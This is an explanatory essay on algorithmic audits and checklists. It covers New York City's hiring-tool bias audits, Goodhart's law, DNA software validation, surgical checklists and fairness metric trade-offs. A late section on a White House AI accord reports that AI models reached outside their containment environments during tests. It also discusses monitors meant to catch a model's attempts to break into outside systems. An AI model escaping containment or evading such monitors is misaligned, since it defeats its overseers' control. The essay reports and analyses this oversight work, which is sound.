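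An assessor doesn't need such rules to begin. Hasan and colleagues list every harm they can find in research, news reports and interviews with the people involved. They then multiply the size of each harm by its likelihood and compare the result with the risk from the closest alternative without AI. For the ranking tool, that alternative might be a recruiter who reads every CV. They decide which bias tests to run only after making this comparison.

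This could work well for the applicants with career breaks. New York's bias audit would miss them, but an assessor who interviewed applicants might hear about the problem and test for it. The assessor could also help the developers fix the rule about missing reviews. Hasan and colleagues add that what assessors learn can help others write better criteria for later audits.

The client can influence an assessment because it and the assessor agree on the scope together, including which results, if any, to publish. Hasan and colleagues fix the scope and the test data before testing starts, so that nobody can change them after seeing a bad result. This helps, but the client has already had a say in what to test. Hasan and colleagues accept that an assessment doesn't offer the independence of an audit, and that their advice may come to nothing if the client isn't committed to acting on it.

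Their article also shows a drawback of confidentiality. It draws on four years of work for clients, but agreements with those clients prevented them from describing any real case. They did the work for BABL AI, a consultancy that also employs Lam and colleagues, so they have a commercial interest in companies buying assessments.

Their argument gives the maker of the ranking tool good reason to hire an assessor if it wants to find out what is wrong with its product, but it gives an employer or a regulator much less reason to accept the assessor's report as proof that the tool is fair. Agreeing on standards would not be enough to solve this. Gujarat's pollution limits were clear, and the auditors the plants hired still reported false readings.

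## What happens when passing the checklist becomes the goal?

The crudest way to pass an audit is to falsify the measurements. An employer can also raise a figure honestly by making whatever change raises it most easily, but the tool may not become fairer in any other respect.

The ranking tool has to pick twelve more women to raise its impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.8. The developers could correct the rule that gives missing reviews the lowest score, but they would have to retrain the tool without knowing how far the ratio would move. It would be quicker to adjust the tool until the twelve women nearest the cut-off get through. Those twelve would benefit from getting an interview, but women with career breaks would stay at the bottom of the list, and the employer would no longer have a low ratio to prompt anyone to find out why.

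### How a target spoils a measure

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Officials had found stable statistical relationships between the quantity of money and the rest of the economy, and they hoped to use them to guide policy. Goodhart observed that such relationships tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's hiring law, adds that measurements become especially unreliable near the cutoff that decides the outcome. One of its examples is that researchers have found creative ways to get their results past the usual threshold for statistical significance.

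The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in a 1997 essay on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern mentions degree results. The more universities and students treat an upper second-class degree as the expected grade, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power explained how an organisation can pass audits without doing better work. Auditors often lack the time or expertise to inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation then has a reason to make that system easy to inspect. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. Some organisations keep the audit away from the work, for example by having one department handle the auditors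 so that everyone else is left alone. In others, the audit starts to dictate the work, and people neglect whatever the auditors don't count.

Both could happen at the company that makes the ranking tool. A compliance manager might order the bias audit every year and file the report without showing it to the developers, much as in Edelman's account of legal managerialism. Or the developers might see every report and work so hard on the ratios for sex and race that they never address career breaks.

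In a satirical paper from 2019, Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin take the problem to its extreme. They imagine a company whose algorithm selects elderly people to be processed into a nutritious slurry. They evaluate the algorithm for fairness, accountability and transparency, three values that researchers commonly apply to algorithms, and find that it falls short. They then correct the differences between demographic groups, give the selected people a way to appeal, and explain how the algorithm reaches its decisions. Although the system still turns old people into food, it now does much better on all three values.

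The joke works because the checklist doesn't cover whether anyone should build the system. Murder is already illegal, so a defender of checklists could fairly say that the list doesn't need to. But few real systems are so clearly illegal. No general law stops an employer from ranking people by a measure that has little to do with the job, and a tool that does this could still get a good result in a bias audit if its rankings were equally poor for every group.

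### Employers that publish nothing

New York City's hiring law sets no minimum impact ratio, but employers still have a reason to aim for at least 0.8, because a lower ratio could help a rejected applicant who sues. Employers can also avoid the audit, because they decide whether the law covers their tool.

In October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers. The students spent up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to candidates from 13. Most of the employers were companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses.

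The roughly 95% of employers with no visible report on their websites were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply to the one it uses, or may never have heard of the law. It may be waiting for an auditor, have finished an audit and kept it private, or have posted the report where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation.

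Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, but their answers don't settle the matter. The law could apply to one employer and not to another that uses the same ranking tool, if the first lets the rankings decide and the second gives equal weight to a recruiter's opinion. An applicant rejected by both would have an audit to read only from the first.

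Some of the 18 employers had posted the same report as the company that sold them the tool, which left 13 different reports with 386 impact ratios. Only nine were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues put the share above 0.8 at 96%, although nine out of 386 implies almost 98%. On either figure, the published results look remarkably good.

One explanation is that the tools are fair. Another is that employers publish only the favorable audits. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms also had clients that paid for an audit of a tool the law covered, then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down its report before their search began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have stopped using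 the tool in New York, but it did not answer when the researchers asked.

Withholding a bad audit can make financial sense, because the fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year and a discrimination case can cost far more. When Wright and colleagues wrote, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could also have used a published ratio against an employer. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, so the threat now comes mainly from private lawsuits.

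The law therefore makes an employer choose between disclosing its results and risking a fine, and disclosure is easiest for employers whose tools do well. Wright and colleagues could not prove that this explains the high ratios, but they doubt that almost every tool in use really meets the threshold.

They did find some benefits, which don't depend on anyone reading the published numbers. One employer in the survey had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, although it still used them elsewhere. Having to commission an audit may also lead employers to discuss what their software does, perhaps for the first time.

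### What the published ratios leave out

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found more audits. They collected 116 from 44 reports, which 31 organisations posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

The 53% can be consistent with the nine low ratios out of 386 because the two studies count different things. A complete audit can contain more than twenty ratios, one for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. A single low ratio puts an audit in the 53%, and a small group can produce one by chance. All the low ratios involved race, alone or together with sex. Still, the 53% shows that employers don't hide every unfavourable number.

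Impact ratios that look good are harder to trust because they leave out applicants whose sex or race is unknown. In 83% of the audits, there was at least one such applicant, and in several, more people were left out of the calculation than included. This can happen without any cheating, since applicants can decline to answer questions about their sex or race.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. It also rejects 20 people whose sex nobody recorded. The published ratio is 0.84, and the true one depends on who the 20 are:

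| The 20 unrecorded people | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 50 / 100 = 0.50 | 42 / 100 = 0.42 | 0.84 |
| All women | 50 / 100 = 0.50 | 42 / 120 = 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Ten women and ten men | 50 / 110 = 0.45 | 42 / 110 = 0.38 | 0.84 |
| All men | 50 / 120 = 0.417 | 42 / 100 = 0.42 | 1.00 |

Missing records do no damage if they are spread evenly. If they are all women, six are enough to take the ratio below 0.8.

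Gerchick and colleagues made a similar calculation for the real audits. Their formula also allows for not knowing whether the missing people were selected. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x people are missing, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit assumes that all the missing people belong to the group and that the tool rejected every one of them. Dividing this limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the lowest possible impact ratio. This lowest ratio was below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios that could be checked.

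Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. The true share is unknown, but even 28% is too high for an employer to offer its ratio as proof that the tool is fair.

Pooled data can hide a problem more completely. Suppose a second employer also uses the ranking tool and interviews 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, and the auditor combines both employers' records, as the law allows. Together the two employers interviewed 420 of 1,400 men and 360 of 1,300 women, which gives a ratio of 0.92. The first employer can publish that figure even though its own ratio is still 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer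 that posted it. Several employers that used HireVue's interview software, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted reports that seemed to use results from the same analysis.

An auditor who doesn't have enough real records may use test data. Only 16% of the reports used it, but some of that data had almost no connection with hiring. In one report, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores will usually give every group about the same result, whatever the tool does to real people. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for all groups.

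Some companies nevertheless described such audits as proof that their tools had no problems. One report, based entirely on test data, used a green, yellow and red dashboard on which every result for the tool was green. One seller wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". An auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

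They blame little of this on employers or auditors breaking the rules. Most of the weaknesses are compatible with full compliance. An employer can get an audit by the deadline without asking for its own data, filling in missing records where it could, or looking at the people it actually interviewed, though it would do all three if it wanted to know whether its tool discriminates.

### Who checks the audits?

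A regulator could catch some of this by reading the reports. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that, between July 2023 and June 2025, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The state auditors did not establish that each one was a violation, but the size of the difference suggests that the city's reviews were superficial.

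The state auditors found that the department, which was supposed to check the audits, didn't use the workbook it had written for such reviews when it decided whether companies had complied. They found that it also hadn't asked the city's technology office for help, though it could have.

The department mainly waited for complaints. On its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, it invites the public to report employers that use a tool without the required audit. But an applicant who never receives a notice has no reason to suspect that software was involved. Complaints could also fail to reach the department. When the state auditors called the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place.

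The department agreed to most of the recommendations in the Comptroller's December 2025 report. They include better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews with companies and demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations would be a real change, because a city official could see which candidates appear on the first page of results.

The city has also become more aggressive in general. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, now heads the department and has more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

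More enforcement will probably produce more audits, but not necessarily fairer tools. DLA Piper recommends that employers expecting closer scrutiny make an inventory of their tools, obtain a valid audit, check that the summary and notices are where the law requires, and keep records of all this. This is sensible legal advice, but none of the steps covers what to do if the audit finds that a tool favours one group, because the law doesn't require the employer to act on that finding.

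### DNA software that meets the standard

A more detailed standard does not solve the problem if its requirements are loose. Crime laboratories in the United States use software to interpret samples that contain DNA from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the sample fits two explanations, one in which the suspect's DNA is present and one in which it isn't. A high ratio can help convict someone. Each laboratory has to test how well the software works in that laboratory before using it in real cases.

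In 2020, a forensic science standards body published ASB 018, a standard that sets requirements for these tests. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* compares it with five laboratory reports on a product called STRmix, two from New York City and one each from Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida. The researchers read each requirement as permissively as they could and concluded that all five audits could count as compliant. Only the Maryland laboratory claimed compliance in its report, and a stricter reader might have failed some of the others.

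The main purpose of such an audit is to find out which kinds of sample the software can't handle, so that the laboratory doesn't use it on them. The five audits recorded errors, but none used them to limit the types of sample that analysts may put through the software. One New York report says that when the software wrongly linked someone to a sample, this was "not a failure of STRmix". Maryland's report found that the software missed true contributors in up to 16% of tests, and concluded that the software had performed as expected. The laboratory had not defined in advance what performance it would accept, so no result could have counted as a failure.

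Two of the laboratories, Palm Beach and Maryland, also made the test easier than real casework by entering the true number of contributors to each sample into the software. An analyst normally has to estimate that number. In one of the New York audits, analysts made their own estimates and guessed too low for 25 of 40 samples with five contributors, which led to some of the software's errors.

The wording of the standard allows all of this. Laboratories must "address" accuracy, "consider" what happens if an analyst misjudges the number of contributors, and carry out "sufficient" studies. A laboratory that tests one sample and writes a paragraph about it has arguably done so. To test whether the software gives consistent results, Maryland used a single four-person sample and New York used eight samples with two to five contributors each, and both satisfy the requirement. The standard refers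 repeatedly to the software's "limitations" but never defines the word or requires a laboratory to list any.

The standard's writers probably chose requirements that laboratories were already meeting. Goodhart's law fits less well, because three of the five audits were finished before the standard existed, so those laboratories could not have been aiming at it. The result for a defendant is much the same, since a laboratory can gain credibility in court without changing anything it does. In one federal case, *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to admit the software's results as evidence.

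Five reports are a small sample. STRmix's makers say 91 American laboratories use the product, but the public database the researchers searched held only these five. The five reports also share wording, partly because some laboratories used a template from the software's developers. Laboratories that keep their reports private may do better or worse.

### The evidence from hospitals

The best-known evidence that a checklist can do a great deal of good comes from surgery. The surgical team goes through the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm, for instance, that they have the right patient and that the patient has received antibiotics. In 2009, Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported that after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted the checklist, deaths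 fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and the share with major complications fell from 11% to 7%.

The study compared each hospital's results with its own earlier results, so other improvements could explain part of the change. A 2015 Norwegian trial dealt with this by introducing the checklist to surgical departments in random order. Complications still fell, from 19.9% to 11.5%, although the drop in deaths was small enough to be due to chance.

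The Canadian province of Ontario pressed all its hospitals to adopt a surgical checklist, with disappointing results. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after adoption. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be chance, and the complication rate hardly changed, even though nearly all the hospitals reported using the checklist almost every time.

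Such reports can be very unreliable. In 2012, researchers watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital whose own records showed that staff had completed the checklist every time. The teams never carried out all 13 items required before the first cut, and on average they carried out four. Ontario's figures for checklist use can't rule out the same problem there, but they don't establish it either. Operations in Ontario were already fairly safe, so there was also less room to improve.

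Even a checklist that people follow can fail to help. A large trial in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, published in 2017, randomly assigned clinics to receive a safe childbirth checklist and months of coaching in using it. After two months, birth attendants with the checklist carried out 73% of the recommended practices, compared with 42% in the other clinics. Yet about 15% of births in each group ended with a death or a serious complication for the mother or baby. A French trial tested whether extra team training would make the surgical checklist work better, and complications fell by about the same amount in hospitals with and without the training.

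The Indian result is the most troubling for audit designers. Observers saw the attendants do more of what the checklist recommended, so they were not merely ticking boxes. But the recommended practices may not have been enough without skilled staff and equipment for emergencies. Similarly, an employer could carry out every item on a good fairness checklist and still reject the same people if its training data are poor and it has no better data.

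### Checklists that developers helped to write

Software teams have less evidence to go on. In 2020, Michael Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a checklist for fairness in AI. The practitioners described existing work on fairness as haphazard and often dependent on one or two committed people, who could harm their careers by holding up a product. They thought a checklist could help by making it normal to raise a concern. At the company that makes the ranking tool, a developer worried about how it treats career breaks could point to an item on the list instead of starting an argument.

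The practitioners also expected a bad checklist to make things worse. If the items were simple yes-or-no questions, or came too late in a project to change anything, teams would tick them and move on. The finished checklist therefore includes many items that prompt discussion and follows the stages of a project from the first idea to the launch. Madaio and colleagues learned what practitioners want from a checklist, but they did not test whether teams that used theirs built fairer products.

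*Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, the DNA study, warns that a standard written with the people who will use it may simply permit what they already do. Laboratories want flexibility, and vague requirements give it to them. The study recommends also involving people with opposing interests, such as defence lawyers, who would have asked why no error rate, however high, counts as a failure. For hiring tools, that would mean letting rejected applicants, or lawyers who represent them, help write the checklist.

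### When a checklist is more than box-ticking

Checklists seem most likely to help when completing an item is itself useful. A nurse who confirms that the patient has had antibiotics has already lowered the risk of infection. But calculating an impact ratio doesn't help any applicant unless someone then finds the cause of the gap and fixes it, which New York's law doesn't require. An item such as "retrain the tool without the missing reviews and compare the rankings" would be closer to the nurse's check.

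The people completing the checklist also need a reason to want the truth. A surgical team is relieved to discover in time that it has the wrong patient, but an employer that discovers a ratio of 0.67 has produced evidence against itself. Requirements therefore have to be tighter for employers than for surgeons. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* recommends that a standard name who must do each task, state the least they must do, and include the intermediate steps that later ones depend on. For example, a laboratory would have to list the samples it intends to analyse before it could claim to have tested a representative range.

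The same approach would repair some of New York's rules. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. An employer without an audit would then find it much harder to say that it didn't need one. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to send their audits to the city, which would keep them all on one public page. At present, some employers replace last year's report with the new one at the same web address, so the old figures disappear.

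Tighter rules can bring Goodhart's problem back, because a precise requirement is easier to target. If a city required a ratio of 0.8, it would get more tools that score 0.81. Wright and colleagues would still accept a minimum, even an arbitrary and blunt one. They reason that current law makes it less risky for a company to withhold a bad result than to prevent one. A minimum would at least give the maker of the ranking tool a reason to get those twelve women an interview.

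Somebody also has to measure the outcome separately from the checklist. Hospitals record deaths whether or not anyone completes a checklist, so researchers were able to discover that Ontario's checklist had achieved little. Nobody keeps a comparable count of people whom hiring software wrongly rejects. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. If the study covers only people who already have jobs, it will miss the applicants whom the tools rejected.

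## Can an audit work before there is agreement on what counts as harm?

Somebody has to decide what makes a rejection wrong before anyone can count the applicants whom hiring software wrongly rejects, and different definitions would give different counts. An employer might count only people who would have done the job well. A civil rights lawyer might ask whether the tool rejects women more often than men, and a parent with a career break might object to any tool that treats time away from work as a fault.

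A harm standard would settle the matter. It is a rule that specifies which outcome counts as a harm, how to measure it and how much of it is too much. The argument for agreeing on one before ordering any audits goes like this:

1. An audit ends in a finding, and an auditor can't reach a finding without a criterion.
2. A criterion for a system's effects needs a measure, such as the impact ratio, and a threshold, such as 0.8.
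3. Nobody can choose a measure or a threshold without some view of which effects are harmful and how serious they are.
4. If no law or public standard supplies that view, the auditor or the client has to.
5. The finding then depends on who chose, and a client can look for an auditor whose choices suit it.

A company that can choose its own audit criterion can get a clean report from accurate readings, whereas factories in Gujarat needed false ones because the state had set the pollution limits.

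### One tool, three tests

An audit's result can depend on which measure the auditor chooses. Suppose a tool screens 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Half of group A and a quarter of group B are qualified. In both groups, the tool selects 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 25 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 20 |
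| Unqualified applicants | 50 | 75 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 15 |
| Total selected | 50 | 35 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 40 / 50 = 80% | 20 / 35 = 57% |

An auditor who compares error rates passes the tool, because qualified people are selected at the same rate in both groups, and so are unqualified people. An auditor who uses the four-fifths rule fails it, because the impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, which is below 0.80. An auditor who checks whether the people selected from each group are equally likely to be qualified also fails it, because 80% of those selected from A are qualified and only 57% of those from B.

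These auditors all calculated correctly, but they disagree about what counts as harm. Requiring equal error rates addresses the concern that a capable person will lose a chance because of their group. The impact ratio addresses the concern that one group gets fewer interviews, whatever the reason. The last test protects people who rely on the tool's choices, such as a recruiter who may start to distrust candidates from B after meeting so many unqualified ones.

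The developers can't simply improve the tool until it passes everything. In 2017, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that connects these quantities within any group:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that is qualified. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people the tool selects, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified people it rejects. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of selected people who are qualified.

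The identity comes from counting the selected people in two ways. In a group of N people, the tool selects N(1 − p) × FPR unqualified people and Np × (1 − FNR) qualified ones. The first number divided by the second must equal (1 − PPV) / PPV, and rearranging gives the formula. It gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group A and 1/3 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group B.

Since p differs between the groups, they can't have the same FPR, FNR and PPV unless the tool stops selecting unqualified people altogether. Even a perfect tool would select 50 people from A and 25 from B, an impact ratio of 0.50. For an imperfect one, each repair makes something else worse:

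| Change for group B | Selected | Impact ratio | Qualified people selected | Unqualified people selected | Share of those selected who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 0.70 | 80% | 20% | 57% |
| Select ten fewer unqualified people | 25 | 0.50 | 80% | 7% | 80% |
| Select five more unqualified people | 40 | 0.80 | 80% | 27% | 50% |
| Select five more qualified people | 40 | 0.80 | 100% | 20% | 63% |

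The last repair looks best, but the developers would need to know which five of the rejected people were qualified. If they could tell, they would presumably use the same knowledge for group A.

A dispute of this kind began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that predicts which criminal defendants will reoffend. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend within two years, the software had rated about 45% of Black people as higher risk, compared with 23% of white people. Northpointe, the software's maker, answered that a higher-risk rating meant much the same for both groups. About 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with that rating reoffended.

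Both calculations were correct. In ProPublica's data, about 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so no software that made mistakes could have satisfied both parties. The parties disagreed about which mistake mattered, so more data would not have resolved the dispute.

The hiring example also depends on what "qualified" means. Suppose it means that a manager would give the person a good performance review, and that managers underrate group B. Of its 75 "unqualified" applicants, 25 would actually do the job well. If the tool selects 20% of them, the same rate as for everyone else labeled unqualified, it picks five. Group B then has 50 capable applicants, as many as group A, but the tool selects only 25 of them, or 50%, compared with 80% in group A. The tool still passes the test of equal error rates because the records wrongly label those 25 applicants as unqualified.

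The impact ratio doesn't use the managers' opinions, so it stays at 0.70. That is a good reason to prefer it when the records are suspect, although an employer that trusts its managers won't be persuaded. A city could stop companies from reporting only their favourite result by requiring auditors to publish all three, but the city would still have to decide which result an employer must fix.

### When the measure drifts from the harm

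People can agree on a measure that doesn't track the harm. In 2021, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues studied the history of impact assessments in other fields and concluded that the people who run an assessment, the people who answer to it and the people with power to demand changes together determine what counts as an impact. They risk settling on numbers that are easy for an organisation to understand and manage but far from what people experience.

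In hiring, for example, employers know whom they interviewed but usually don't know what became of the people they rejected, so a convenient measure compares selection rates between groups, such as men and women. If ten employers buy the same tool, a man with a career break might be rejected by all ten and stay unemployed for a year. Every employer's impact ratio could still be 1, because the tool selects enough other men to make the rates for men and women equal.

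Metcalf and colleagues want the impacts people measure to stay as close as possible to harms, with help from the communities affected. Other fields rely on indirect measures too. Doctors treat high blood pressure because researchers have followed patients and found that it predicts strokes. To use an impact ratio with similar confidence, a regulator would want evidence that tools with better ratios leave fewer capable people out of work.

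The size of a gap between groups may also be a poor guide to what people care about. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (November 2026), Alexander, Li and colleagues had a language model play invented characters, each with a stated race, gender identity or political ideology. The model chose between two actions in everyday situations, such as ordering lunch or caring for a feverish child. They used 20 characters per group and measured the gap between the group most likely to choose an action and the group least likely to.

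They found 506 situations with a statistically significant gap. Then 500 American adults compared pairs drawn from 306 of these, choosing 8,010 times which of the two cases more deserved a review for bias. Participants gave larger gaps higher priority only when the groups differed in political ideology, and the correlation was a modest 0.26. For race and gender identity, the correlations were close to zero, at 0.04 and 0.06. Participants gave more weight to cases with high stakes and to cases in which every character in a group had made the same choice.

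Every case had a significant gap, so the study doesn't show that people would be indifferent between a large gap and none. The participants were also judging simulated characters rather than real people who had lost something. But the study does cast doubt on any rule that ranks problems only by the size of a disparity.

Asking the public to define harm would not be simple either. When different participants judged the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Some also excused gaps that matched a stereotype. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look scared, while another thought it fitted. Alexander and colleagues therefore recommend using such rankings to guide further investigation, not as the sole basis for deciding whether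 a disparity is harmful.

### The missing pass mark in hiring

New York City's Local Law 144 specifies what auditors must measure but sets no passing threshold, so an auditor who says a tool "passed" must have chosen the threshold.

Auditors usually take the 0.8 threshold from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, it is only a rule of thumb, and a smaller gap in selection rates can still count as adverse impact. Adverse impact isn't necessarily illegal, since an employer can defend a selection method as related to the job and necessary for the business.

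The federal government has since turned against the legal idea behind the rule. Under this idea, called disparate impact, a neutral-looking policy can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally. In April 2025, President Trump ordered that such cases be given low priority and directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to take "appropriate action" to eliminate these claims from its enforcement, including by dismissing lawsuits, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the agency's guidance on adverse impact in AI hiring tools is no longer on its website.

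On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the disparate impact provisions of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them. The office named the Uniform Guidelines in its opinion. The Justice Department said the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal results regardless of intent.

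Former EEOC leaders disagree. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that Supreme Court decisions have long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible. They also criticise the opinion for relying heavily on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined.

Federal agencies have acted on the opinion. The government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules on 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. In December, the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, as the human resources association SHRM reports in *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). On 8 December, the agency also voted to stop requiring tens of thousands of companies to report their workforce demographics, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency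 drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026).

Title VII hasn't changed. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact after the guidelines disappear, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out. A rejected applicant can still sue, and New York still requires the ratios.

The dispute is about what counts as harm, so more accurate calculations can't settle it. If a tool has an impact ratio of 0.67, the former EEOC leaders would see a possible violation, while the Justice Department is more worried about what the employer might do to raise the figure. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the case in which Scalia wrote that concurrence, the Supreme Court held that New Haven, Connecticut, had unlawfully discriminated by throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black ones. An employer that adjusts the ranking tool so that twelve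 more women pass could therefore face a claim from the men those women displace.

### The White House accord

The most prominent AI audits now planned in the United States have no agreed thresholds. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside the environments meant to contain them during tests, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

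Each company committed itself to four layers of controls and audits, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
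2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

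The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards and best practices. The signatories accepted that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense, but the accord creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

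The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" for the board committee to meet by the January date to review compliance. The accord listed xAI, but the White House listed SpaceX, another of Musk's companies. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

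The companies can therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards. This needn't cause trouble, since an auditor can spend January reading documents and several of the companies already have their own safety frameworks, but the companies also write the standards, which is a larger problem.

An audit can test whether a system is "operating as intended," but the company decides what is intended. Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch half of its model's attempts to break into outside systems. If the monitor catches half, the auditor can truthfully report that it operates as intended. Another company's monitor might catch 97% and get a worse report because the company was aiming for 99%.

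The accord does identify some harms, most clearly hacking, where an auditor could treat any unauthorised break-in as a failure. It specifies neither a measure nor a threshold for biological and chemical threats, so an auditor would have to ask the company how much help a model may give someone who wants to make a weapon.

Audit firms with a commercial interest in the outcome have criticised the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so a rule that favoured accredited firms would help it. Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing partly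 that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut. Their interest is a reason to be wary of their proposed remedies, but anyone can check the omissions against the accord's terms.

Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations had proposed some of the missing rules in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these rules, evaluators would keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings, and AI companies would not own or govern them. These conditions would make findings more honest, but evaluators would still need a standard for how much danger is too much.

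*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would have the government decide what counts as harm before audits begin. Within six months, federal agencies and national laboratories would publish a scale of hazard levels, like the biosafety levels used in biology, with required safeguards for each. Independent examiners would then check the safeguards from inside the companies. Without such standards, according to the proposal, "nothing else works", because examiners would have no requirements to enforce.

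### The case for auditing first

The dispute over disparate impact has lasted for decades, and legislators who wait for agreement on what counts as harm may never order an audit. They may also make worse decisions without audits, since they would be setting limits for problems nobody has measured. The best-known audit of a commercial AI product had no legal standard to apply, but the companies it named improved their products.

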